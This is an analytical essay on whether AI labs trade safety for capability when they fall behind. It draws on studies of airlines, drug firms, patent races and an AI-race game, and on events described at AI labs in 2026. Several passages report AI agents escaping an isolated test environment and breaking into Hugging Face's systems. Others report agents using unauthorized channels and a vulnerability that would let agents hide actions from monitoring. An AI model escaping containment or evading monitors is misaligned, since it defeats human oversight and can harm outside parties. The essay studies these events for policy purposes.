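An invented lab has 100 researchers to divide between capability and safety. If it optimizes, it moves people until one more researcher would add as much value to safety as to capability. Suppose that the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, and that capability has three times the weight of safety. The lab then maximizes

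3√c + √s

where c and s are the numbers of people working on capability and safety. The best split is 90 and 10. If a rival's release raises the weight on capability from 3 to 4, the split becomes 94 and 6. If an incident then shows that safety work is worth twice as much as the lab had thought, the split becomes 80 and 20.

A lab that uses sequential attention also starts with 90 people on capability and 10 on safety, and its safety target is to have no serious incidents. When its model falls behind, the lab moves five people from safety to capability. The model is still behind the next quarter, so the lab moves the other five. Nobody compares the lost safety work with the gain in capability, because safety still looks satisfactory. After an incident, managers might move 40 people to safety, then move most of them back once the problem seems fixed.

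The neglect could last a long time. If the chance of a serious incident is 2% a quarter with ten safety researchers and 12% with none, a lab with none still has a 53% chance of getting through five quarters without a serious incident. Its record would then look perfect even though its risk was six times as high as with ten researchers.

The theory therefore predicts that a lab falling short of its capability goal will neglect safety as long as safety looks satisfactory, and that after an incident it will put safety ahead of capability. The prediction depends on three premises, each of which is open to some doubt.

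Managers can compare safety with a target only if they can measure it. Labs have partial measures, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and counts of known incidents, but the number of known incidents depends on how thoroughly a lab looks for them. In 2026 OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its AI agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A less thorough review would have found fewer of these actions and made OpenAI appear safer.

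The two goals must also compete for the same resources, and they often do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the model use it covers. But some safety work also improves the product, because customers want models that do what they are told. A lab with enough slack can fund both goals, and a security engineer may not be much help in capability research.

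The least realistic premise is that leaders attend to one goal at a time. Large labs have permanent safety teams that keep working regardless of benchmark scores. Sequential attention is more plausible for decisions that reach senior executives, such as whether to delay a release, because those executives are few and have little time.

### Airline accidents and profit targets

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied the records of large US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. He found that accidents were most frequent when airlines were close to their profit targets, and less frequent when they missed or beat those targets by a wide margin (Dawn, 2015). If firms neglected safety whenever profits were too low, accidents should instead have become more common the further profits fell below target.

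This pattern makes sense if a small saving on maintenance or training can help an airline reach its target only when it is already close. Madsen suggests that managers near their target may pay less attention to safety without realizing it. But a manager whose bonus depends on the target would also have a good reason to save money at that point, so the pattern does not rule out optimizing. If labs behave similarly, the dangerous time may be the last few weeks before a promised release, or when a lab is one point short of first place, rather than when it is far behind.

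Gaba and Greve (2019), in *Safe or Profitable?*, found that after an accident, less profitable airlines responded more strongly to safety problems than profitable airlines did. This is surprising because, if managers always dealt with profit first, less profitable airlines should put off replacing aircraft that have a poor safety record. Replacement is expensive, since the airline sells at a discount and buys at a premium.

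INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that after an accident left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly, airlines with above-average safety records increased their aircraft sales by 55% if their profits were low and by 29% if their profits were high. Among airlines with below-average records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell.

Gaba and Greve's explanation is that when an airline falls short on both goals, its managers start to worry about failure and give priority to the goal that matters more for survival. A profitable airline can survive a scandal that might put a financially weak one out of business.

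The same article mentions good evidence that safety records get worse when profits are low. Senior managers may suspect that cost-cutting elsewhere in the company has made flying less safe, and replace aircraft to compensate. Financial pressure could therefore weaken everyday safety but strengthen the reaction to an accident. The reaction may be weaker at AI labs. No frontier lab appears to have failed because of a safety incident, so their leaders have less reason to connect safety with survival.

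### Misconduct by weak and strong performers

Misconduct is a more deliberate way of protecting one goal at the expense of another. Jared Harris and Philip Bromiley (2007) found that companies were more likely to have misstated their accounts if they performed very poorly compared with their industry, or if stock options made up a large part of the chief executive's pay. The first finding is consistent with companies responding to a performance shortfall, and the second with managers responding to what they personally stand to gain.

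Yuri Mishina and co-authors (2010) found that the large US manufacturers in their sample were more likely to act illegally when they were beating their own aspirations or investors' expectations. The researchers suggested that such companies fear they can't keep up their results, and that success makes managers overconfident.

These studies give little support to the idea that only laggards cut corners. A leading lab may feel pressure to repeat its last success because that success raised its historical aspiration. But falsifying accounts or breaking the law is usually deliberate, whereas the theory of sequential attention describes managers who neglect safety because they are not thinking about it.

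### When one result is good and the other is bad

Companies often get good news on one goal and bad news on another. Sequential attention implies that the good news makes no difference until the company has fixed the more important problem. Keil, Syrigos and colleagues (2023), in *(In)Consistent Performance Feedback and the Locus of Search*, tested this against the alternative that managers protect their self-image by emphasizing whichever result looks good.

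Keil and colleagues followed 98 established drug companies from 1993 to 2021. The primary goal was the number of drug candidates that passed late-stage trials, which mainly test whether a drug works. The secondary goal was the number that passed early-stage trials, which mainly test whether it is safe. They counted two kinds of distant search: new trials in disease areas where the company had run none for five years, and trials of drugs it had licensed or bought from others.

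When late-stage results were one standard deviation further below target, companies started about 0.8 more projects in unfamiliar disease areas, a large increase given the average of about one a year. But when early-stage results were good, the same shortfall was associated with about 0.6 fewer such projects. Companies also brought in fewer drugs from outside, and the total number of new trials no longer rose significantly.

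These results contradict strict sequential attention, because the secondary goal mattered while the primary one was still not being met. They fit the self-image explanation, although Keil and colleagues did not observe what managers were thinking. An optimizer could have reasoned differently from the same numbers, concluding that a company with many promising drugs in early trials already has future late-stage candidates and so has less need to look elsewhere.

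This suggests that a good safety record might reduce the pressure on an AI lab to fix a weak model, since its leaders could describe the lab as the careful one. They could also respond to a safety incident by pointing to their model's scores. In that case, an incident would not shift their attention from performance to safety as reliably as the simple theory predicts.

### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident

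In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges early signs. In late May, an internal team had seen agents communicating through an unauthorized channel and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of this behavior. Staff fixed the faults they knew about, and the tests resumed.

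OpenAI already had monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. The company later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The case resembles neglect under a satisfactory safety record, since people had the warning signs but nobody treated them as a shortfall. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the neglect. OpenAI says it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and a firm that optimized with limited computing power would do the same.

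On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, moved staff to safety and security, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause.

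Sequential attention predicts that a shift of people and computing power will follow an incident, but the incident was only one of two reasons OpenAI gave for the shift. It also cited preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules, which require stronger safeguards at that level. In the theory's terms, the target rose while the safeguards stayed the same. A lab can therefore fall short on safety without an accident, because its capability research has gone well.

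Chief executive Sam Altman said that no single event had decided the matter, and described a series of research observations as capabilities rose faster than expected (杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI did not regard the measures as simply a reaction to the breach. Companies have an interest in appearing to plan ahead, but an optimizer would respond to both the observations and the breach, because both raised its estimate of the risk. Political pressure may also have mattered. Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate at the time, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026), and that changed the likely consequences of carrying on.

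OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and released the model that month. Also in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on October 1, as BNN Bloomberg reports.

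Problemistic search likewise ends when the problem appears to be solved. But an optimizer would also restart once its safeguards passed a good test. A better way to distinguish the two accounts would be to see whether OpenAI keeps the costly monitoring after a long period without incidents. If it cut the monitoring because a year without incidents had made safety look satisfactory, that would favor the behavioral theory. An optimizer would first ask whether the monitoring had prevented incidents.

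### When rivals drop their safeguards

The Critical threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI introduced the current version in April 2025, it wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

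The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). It seems to have remained in force through the events of 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and on September 1 its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement. By then the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

OpenAI's clause resembles a social aspiration because it ties a safety target to rivals' safeguards. But social aspirations usually refer to the average peer, whereas one careless developer is enough to trigger this clause, however careful the others are. The clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements but does not commit it to raising them if a rival's safeguards are better.

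In an invented example, OpenAI requires safeguards worth 80 points, four rivals also have 80, and a fifth releases a dangerous system with 50. The five rivals average 74, so a target based on the average would fall by 6 points. OpenAI's clause would allow any level above 50 that did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The permitted level would therefore depend on OpenAI's own judgment of that risk, made under competitive pressure.

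The condition is based on an optimizer's reasoning. If attackers can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding the same help protects the public less, but the lab gives up just as much by withholding it. The argument is much weaker for accidents inside a lab, because a rival's poor security does not make a model OpenAI is training any less likely to escape.

OpenAI has not announced any use of the clause. The clause's main effect so far may be on rivals' expectations. A rival that expects OpenAI to match a lower standard has less to gain by lowering its own, but it may also worry less about being the only lab that critics blame.

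### The 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026, soon after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with much of this but believed Anthropic was trying its best. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collects these statements and describes executives who want governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field.

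An optimizing firm could ask for common restraint while continuing to race. In several of the AI-race models, every firm would be better off if all slowed down, but a firm that slows down alone loses the prize and remains exposed to the disaster. Each firm should therefore welcome a rule that binds everyone.

An optimizer should also welcome inspections, because without them it could not trust its rivals to follow the rule. The New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. An optimizer might do this if it objected to the details, or if its public warnings were easy to make and its real aim was to avoid regulation.

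Another explanation is that a lab is a coalition, as Cyert and March thought, so its scientists can sincerely ask for a slowdown while its lobbyists try to keep costs down. But members can leave if the organization neglects what they care about, as Coxon's departure shows. If a lab depends on a few hundred researchers, its safety record could therefore matter for its survival even if it never has a serious accident.

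The timing of the calls does little to separate the theories. They came after a safety incident, when a behavioral firm should attend to safety, and just after a very successful release, when it had resources to spare for it. But an optimizing firm would also have had reason to make the calls then, because it had learned from the same events that models were both more capable and harder to contain.

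Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because China would not join it, and said that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Taken literally, this ranks staying ahead of China above every other goal, with no trade-off between them. A government that followed it would consider safety only when it felt sure of its lead. An optimizing government might also refuse to pause alone, but would ask how much of its lead it would have to give up for a given reduction in risk.

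### What each account implies for policy

If labs optimize, governments can make them safer by changing what they gain and lose. Suppose cutting a model's safety testing from eight weeks to two saves a lab $50 million and raises the chance of a serious incident by one percentage point. A $2 billion penalty for such an incident adds $20 million to the expected cost of cutting the testing, so the lab still cuts it. A $6 billion penalty adds $60 million, so the lab keeps the longer tests.

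An aspiration-driven lab that considers its safety satisfactory might not do this calculation at either penalty. It needs a visible shortfall. A rule that requires eight weeks of testing creates one as soon as somebody reports that the lab tested for two, even if the fine is small. The main policy tools would therefore work differently under the two accounts:

| Policy | Aspiration-driven lab | Optimizing lab |
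|---|---|---|
| Larger penalty for causing harm | Little change until an incident or a lawsuit draws attention | More safety work as soon as the penalty outweighs the savings |
| Minimum standard with a small fine | Looks for a remedy if it is below the standard | May pay the fine and carry on |
| Public reports of incidents | Reacts if they make its own safety look inadequate | Reacts if they change its estimate of the risk or its reputation |
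| Smaller prize for coming first | Little change while its capability target stays the same | Slows down |

If labs satisfice, a minimum standard may lead some of them to do less safety work. A lab that used to test for twelve weeks may come to regard eight as good enough if the standard requires only eight. A fixed standard can also become too weak as models improve, which is a reason to tie it to capability, as OpenAI's thresholds do.

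Some legal minimums already exist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Unlike a target that depends on rivals, a legal minimum does not fall when a competitor drops its safeguards.

Research on railroads gives some support to incident reporting. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007), Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate differed from its aspiration level, it learned less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. *My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), a later study of the same industry and period, found that railroads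 learned more from others' accidents than from their own. Much of this learning came through outside investigators' recommendations and new regulations.

Something similar happened in AI in 2026. Axios reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Anthropic had presumably considered its safety satisfactory on this point until a rival's accident gave it a reason to check. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure was enough to prompt that check, but labs may not always disclose their incidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and that he wanted one.

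Outside investigators can also find problems that a lab has missed. In a 2026 pilot review, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

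Heavy penalties for reported incidents give an optimizing lab a reason to look for incidents less carefully, and an aspiration-driven lab can keep its record satisfactory in the same way. A regulator could reduce this problem by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself, provided outside inspectors have a realistic chance of discovering what a lab has hidden.

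## Evidence on whether falling behind leads to riskier choices

How labs behave when they fall behind partly determines whether penalties or visible standards would do more to keep them careful. Researchers have not observed this directly inside frontier labs. They have studied similar situations in a game about AI development, in patent-race experiments, among weightlifters and in a few technology industries, and their results differ.

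### A laboratory AI race

The experiment closest to the question is by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company in a technology race. A race worked as follows:

1. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps.
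2. Each player also earned a small payment. Unsafe paid 1.4 units more than Safe, whatever the other player did.
3. After the fifth round and every later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending.
4. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. In a tie, each player got 50.
5. Winners and tied players then faced a possible setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

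Choosing Unsafe therefore increased safety risk, but only for the player who chose it, since a setback hurt nobody else.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and they failed. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. A separate measure of each player's taste for risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added the version with a 10% maximum risk because players were not behaving as the researchers' model had predicted. In that version, the share of Unsafe choices rose to 64%.

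The results about falling behind come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and estimates how the odds of choosing Unsafe varied with the state of the race. The rival's last move had the clearest influence. If a player had just chosen Safe and the race was roughly even, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

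Position had a weaker effect. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance). A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 57% of the time when one step behind. Without a control for the player's first move of the race, the estimated decrease was 0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113).

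The effect also depended on what the players had just done. The regression includes an interaction term of +0.466 that applies after the player's own Unsafe move, which more than offsets the −0.296. Adding up the published coefficients gives the following estimates:

| Previous round | Change in log-odds per step of lead | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind, if 50% when level |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | 57% |
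| Player chose Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 52% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 46% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | 45% |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly less likely to repeat it if they were behind. In a regression without interaction terms, position had no significant effect. The evidence that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is therefore weaker than the study's title suggests.

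The analysis may also understate the effect. Players who prefer Unsafe get ahead by choosing it, so they are overrepresented among the leaders in any round, which can hide a tendency to take risks when behind. This would explain why the effect looks stronger after controlling for the first move. Assigning head starts at random would address the problem better than that control does.

### Why a laggard in this game should choose Unsafe

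Even a strong effect of position would not have supported the behavioral theory over optimization. Only winners and tied players face the setback, so an optimizer would also take more risk when behind. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Each Unsafe choice then adds 10 percentage points to a player's setback risk. The choice brings 1.4 units to a player who is certain to win or certain to lose, but the added risk lowers the winner's expected payoff by more than 10 units and does not affect the loser's.

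An optimizer in the game should choose Safe when far ahead and Unsafe when hopelessly behind, even if it has no target in mind. The discouragement effect also cannot appear in the game, because a player who gives up saves nothing by slowing down, whereas a lab that gives up can cancel a training run and keep the money.

An experimenter could distinguish between the two theories by changing players' targets but not their payoffs. For example, half the players could see how far the average company had advanced by the same round in earlier races. If players below that average chose Unsafe more often than similar players who had not seen it, the result would favor the behavioral theory. This assumes that seeing the average did not help players work out how to win.

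Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of the game with four strategies. Two always make the same choice, and the other two start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. None of the strategies depends on who is ahead, yet the model broadly reproduces the differences between the three versions of the game. If labs behave this way, a rival's decision to cut safety testing might affect them more than a rival's higher benchmark score.

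### The same race played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), whose co-authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, reported how language models played the game. The researchers first checked whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, could follow the race at all.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
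| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Working out the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

A model that gets the rules right but loses track of the score cannot respond sensibly to falling behind. The model's choices also depended on how the game was presented. Under the same rules, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61% when the researchers showed it the consequences of each option.

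The other models chose Unsafe at very different rates. In the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for humans. These models are more capable than the one that took the full set of checks, so they may have followed the race better, but the checks do not show this.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which seemed to support the idea that players that fall behind take more risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect a selection effect, because a model that often chooses Unsafe tends to become the leader. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position unless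 the prompt described the executive's attitude to risk.

That description affected choices far more than position did. In the models tested with all six levels of risk tolerance, going from the lowest to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people who run AI companies would react to a shortfall. Its new analysis of the human study's data did confirm that study's arithmetic, giving a position coefficient of −0.295.

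### Effort in patent-race experiments

Players in patent-race experiments can save money by giving up, so these experiments allow for the discouragement effect. But they measure effort rather than risk, so they only show whether players who fall behind try harder.

Zizzo's 2002 experiment tested the 1987 Harris and Vickers model, in which the leader works harder than the follower. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps when the followers were far behind, and the gap between players mostly did not affect investment as the model predicted. These results count against the model but do not support problemistic search, which predicts that followers will invest more than leaders.

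Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found a pattern closer to discouragement. Their 94 participants played 470 two-person races to 16 points for a prize. In each round, a player could invest 0, 1 or 2 points at increasing cost, and both players gained an extra point if both invested. Some races started level, while in others one player had a head start of two or four points. In theory, a follower who is at least two points behind should stop investing at once.

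| Position in the round | Average investment, long races | Average investment, short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Leader | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Follower | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order matches the theory, but the followers invested much more than they should have under it. Players with a head start won about 95% of the time, so most of their rivals' investment was wasted. Some of the followers' investment was reasonable, because a follower only one point behind still has a chance of catching up. The rest could reflect a refusal to accept a shortfall, or miscalculation.

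Followers' average investment also fell as they gained experience, from 1.10 in the first half of the session to 0.95 in the second when the long races came first, and from 0.97 to 0.59 when the short races came first. People who play ten races in two hours can learn when to give up, but a lab's executives may see only a few flagship models succeed or fail, so they have less opportunity to learn this.

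According to Kassab and Xie, in a 2018 experiment by Philippe Aghion and co-authors, stronger competition increased research by firms that were level with their rivals and reduced research by laggards. This favors the optimizing account, because competition in the experiment changed how much firms could earn, not what they regarded as satisfactory.

### Weightlifters and medal places

Researchers who study risk in firms usually see only results, and a bad result may come from a risky plan or from a safe plan carried out poorly. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, avoided this problem by studying weightlifting, in which athletes announce a weight before attempting it. A heavier weight earns a better score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail, so the announced weight directly measures how much risk the athlete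 is taking.

The data cover 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete has six attempts, and their rank often changes between attempts. Genakos and Pagliero could therefore control for ability by comparing the same athlete at different ranks within a single competition.

Weightlifters took more risk when they were behind, but only up to a point. The weight they announced for their next attempt rose from first place to sixth, where it was at least 1.8 kg heavier than in first, or about half the usual increase between attempts. The difference shrank at lower ranks and was no longer distinguishable from zero after 17th place.

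Genakos and Pagliero attribute this to the athletes' incentives. Most of the rewards go to the top three, and lower-ranked athletes are less likely to catch up. As they expected, the largest differences between neighboring ranks were between first and second and between third and fourth, where the medals end.

The difference at the medal line also fits the behavioral theory, because an athlete in fourth place might take more risk after just missing a top-three target. The decline after sixth place is harder for that theory to explain, since in its simplest form a larger shortfall should lead to more risk. The shifting-focus model allows for caution near failure, but a weightlifter in 15th place faces no threat comparable to bankruptcy. The athlete may have adopted a more modest target, such as a place in the top ten, but the data contain no evidence of this. On balance, the study supports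 optimization over the behavioral theory.

If labs behaved like weightlifters, those just behind the leader would take the most risk, and those far behind would be as cautious as the leader. But there are so few frontier labs that perhaps hardly any are far behind.

The study also found that leaders performed worse. An athlete was at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when in sixth place than when in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to pressure. An observer who saw only the failed lifts might mistake the leaders' poorer performance for recklessness. Someone who judges an AI lab's boldness by how often its projects fail could make the same mistake.

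### Disk drives, computers and drugs

Studies of real industries cover companies with large budgets but rarely reveal the companies' targets. Lerner (1997) found in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* that disk drive firms trailing the leader innovated more. The result held after controls for technological opportunity, financing constraints and firm turnover.

Lerner saw this as support for Reinganum's optimizing model, in which a leader has more existing profits to lose. Problemistic search predicts the same pattern, but the pattern was weaker where firms made drives for use in their own products, which slightly favors the optimizing model. Such a firm can fall just as far behind technically, but it probably loses fewer sales when a rival makes a better drive. Problemistic search could also explain the weaker pattern, because these firms may not compare themselves with companies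 that sell drives and so would not notice a shortfall.

Yale economist Igami later used disk drive data from 1981 to 1998 to examine why established manufacturers adopted new technology later than new entrants. The established manufacturers had lower costs and good reasons to act before their rivals, but a new drive would take sales from their existing ones. This loss explained at least 51% of the difference in timing. Igami's model assumes that firms optimize, so it shows that optimization can account for much of the delay, but it doesn't test whether complacency also contributed.

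The same loss is probably smaller for many AI labs, because a customer who pays a monthly subscription usually keeps paying when a new model replaces the old one. Complacency would therefore be a more plausible explanation for a slowdown at a leading lab with mostly subscription income than for one at a disk drive maker.

The computer industry offers further evidence that laggards try to catch up. Doraszelski cites Lerner's study as well as Khanna's *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry* (1995) for this. Gottinger's *Technological Races in Global Industries* (2001) also describes a robust tendency for firms to increase their efforts when they fall behind.

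Gottinger adds that computer makers were running two separate races. One group competed at the technical frontier. The other, made up of leading Japanese manufacturers, trailed the first and competed mainly within itself. A firm in the second group reached each level of performance later but more cheaply, partly because it could learn which approaches had worked for the leaders. An optimizing firm might choose this position, while a satisficing firm might accept it because the firms it compared itself with were no further ahead.

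Drug companies seem to have raced much less. For *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson obtained internal data on individual research programs at ten major drug companies. After they accounted for events that affected all the companies, such as scientific advances, one company's investment was only weakly related to its rivals'. A company's research was also more productive when its rivals' research went well, probably because it learned from their results.

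Cockburn and Henderson's results are evidence against a simple race in which each company matches its rivals' spending. They are also evidence against a simple behavioral account in which a rival's success makes a company dissatisfied, so it spends more. But the companies may have responded by changing the direction of their research rather than their budgets. Cockburn and Henderson also warn that optimizing firms can behave in many different ways, so the results do not rule out strategic behavior.

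Together, the industry studies support the idea that trailing firms often innovate more. They offer much less evidence that these firms accept a wider range of possible outcomes, and none compares the effect of missing a target with the effect of a change in payoffs.

### What famous cases leave out

The best-known stories about AI labs involve laggards that took dramatic action, as in the emergencies at Google, Meta and OpenAI. Journalists have good reason to cover such stories, which makes the record misleading. For example, if 20 labs are behind and 20 are ahead, five in each group might make a bold bet. If the press reports 80% of the laggards' bets and 20% of the leaders', readers will hear about four bold laggards and one bold leader, even though both groups made bold bets at the same rate.

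It therefore helps to look for less familiar cases, such as leaders that made risky choices and laggards that did not. The table gives some examples, though others could reasonably classify them differently.

| | Bold choice | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | OpenAI's early work on reasoning models, 2023 | Google's decision not to release LaMDA widely, 2021–2022 |
| Behind | Meta's new AI laboratory, 2025 | Amazon's Nova models, 2024, and OpenAI's concentration on ChatGPT, 2025 |

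Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in preview in September 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already beaten OpenAI's main model on several benchmarks. OpenAI had begun the work much earlier, however, so o1 is poor evidence that falling behind leads to riskier choices. In May 2023, OpenAI published research on rewarding a model for each correct step of a mathematical solution. That November, Reuters reported on an internal project called Q*, which it later identified as a forerunner of the reasoning work. For most of 2023, no rival clearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4.

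Slack search, in which firms use spare resources to experiment, explains OpenAI's early work on reasoning well, since Microsoft had announced a large new investment in the company in January 2023. The work is harder to reconcile with the idea that a leader relaxes once it is ahead. It only mildly contradicts the prediction that an optimizing leader avoids outcome risk, because OpenAI kept improving its existing models and may have used only a small share of its resources for the early reasoning work.

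OpenAI's leaders may also not have felt ahead. The company's stated aim is artificial general intelligence, and even the best model in 2023 was far short of that. But if an observer may assume a target this high, the behavioral theory can explain any bet by any lab, so no case could count against it.

Stargate was a much larger commitment. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced plans to spend $500 billion on AI data centers in the United States over four years. OpenAI was in a strong position at the time, having just presented early results for o3, the successor to o1. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model the day before the announcement, but this cannot have prompted the plan, because The Information had reported on a proposed $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate in March 2024.

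Like the shipbuilders' factory expansions, Stargate mainly increased the amount at risk. But its partners were to provide much of the money, so the headline figure overstates how much OpenAI itself was risking. The project fits patent-race models in which the leader works hardest, but not the idea of a satisfied leader.

Amazon lagged behind and had plenty of money, but it acted cautiously. When it introduced its Nova models in December 2024, it emphasized their low price and speed and did not try to build the most capable model on the market. By then it had also committed $8 billion to Anthropic. Under the shifting-focus model, a company so far from its survival point would act boldly if its target were first place on benchmarks. Amazon's target was more likely growth in its cloud business, which can sell other companies' models as well as its own.

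These cases show only that leaders sometimes gamble and that laggards sometimes don't. Estimating whether laggards gamble more often, and by how much, requires a list of all the bets that labs made or declined, including those that nobody wrote about.

### A study that could decide the matter

Such a study would start from each decision to commit computing power to a major model. It would use the date of that decision, because a lab may start a project while it is ahead and release the result after falling behind, as happened with o1. Using the release date would misclassify such a project as one begun while the lab was behind.

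They would then need to record several things about each decision:

| What to record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Performance gap | The lab's best score minus its rivals' best, and minus its own earlier trend, on tests that stay the same |
| Target | Internal plans, bonus schemes and statements made before the results were known |
| Distance from current practice | Ratings by engineers who do not know which lab made the decision or whether it was behind |
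| Stake | The project's share of the lab's computing power |
| Outcome risk | The range of results that independent forecasters expect in advance |
| Distance from failure | Months of cash, and the conditions that funders have set |
| Safety risk | Tests that the lab shortened, skipped or added before release |

The forecasts have to come first because success makes a project look safer in hindsight.

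Gottinger suggests measuring how often a firm innovates when it is ahead and when it is behind, and whether it tries to overtake the leader or only to stay close. The second measure would help identify a lab's target, because a lab that repeatedly stops searching once it is close to the leader probably does not aim for first place. Researchers should count attempts to overtake as well as successes, since several laggards may try at once and most of them must fail.

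A study of AI developers would have a small sample. Eight developers making three major decisions a year from 2023 to 2026 would provide only 96 decisions. A study needs about 1,110 independent observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as the −0.084 that Blettner and colleagues found, at the usual significance level. Eight developers would take about 46 years to make that many decisions at the same rate.

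With 96 independent decisions, researchers could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.28 or stronger. But one lab's decisions are not independent, because the same people make many of them. If the correlation between decisions within a lab were 0.2, the 96 decisions would contain only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the smallest reliably detectable correlation would be about 0.49. A finding of no significant effect would then be very weak evidence that there is no effect.

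Unreleased models also make it hard to tell which labs believe they are behind. Suppose a lab's public model scores 50 and its rival's scores 60, but the lab has an unreleased model that scores 64. If the lab makes no bold bet, it looks as though it stayed cautious after falling behind, when its managers may think they are ahead.

Misclassifying leaders and laggards would make a real effect look smaller. If 40% of true laggards and 20% of true leaders make bold bets, the difference is 20 percentage points. If the two groups are equally large and researchers put a fifth of each in the wrong group, they will observe rates of 36% and 24%, a difference of 12 points. The effect could also look larger than it is if labs hid failed bets, because researchers would then see mainly the bets that succeeded.

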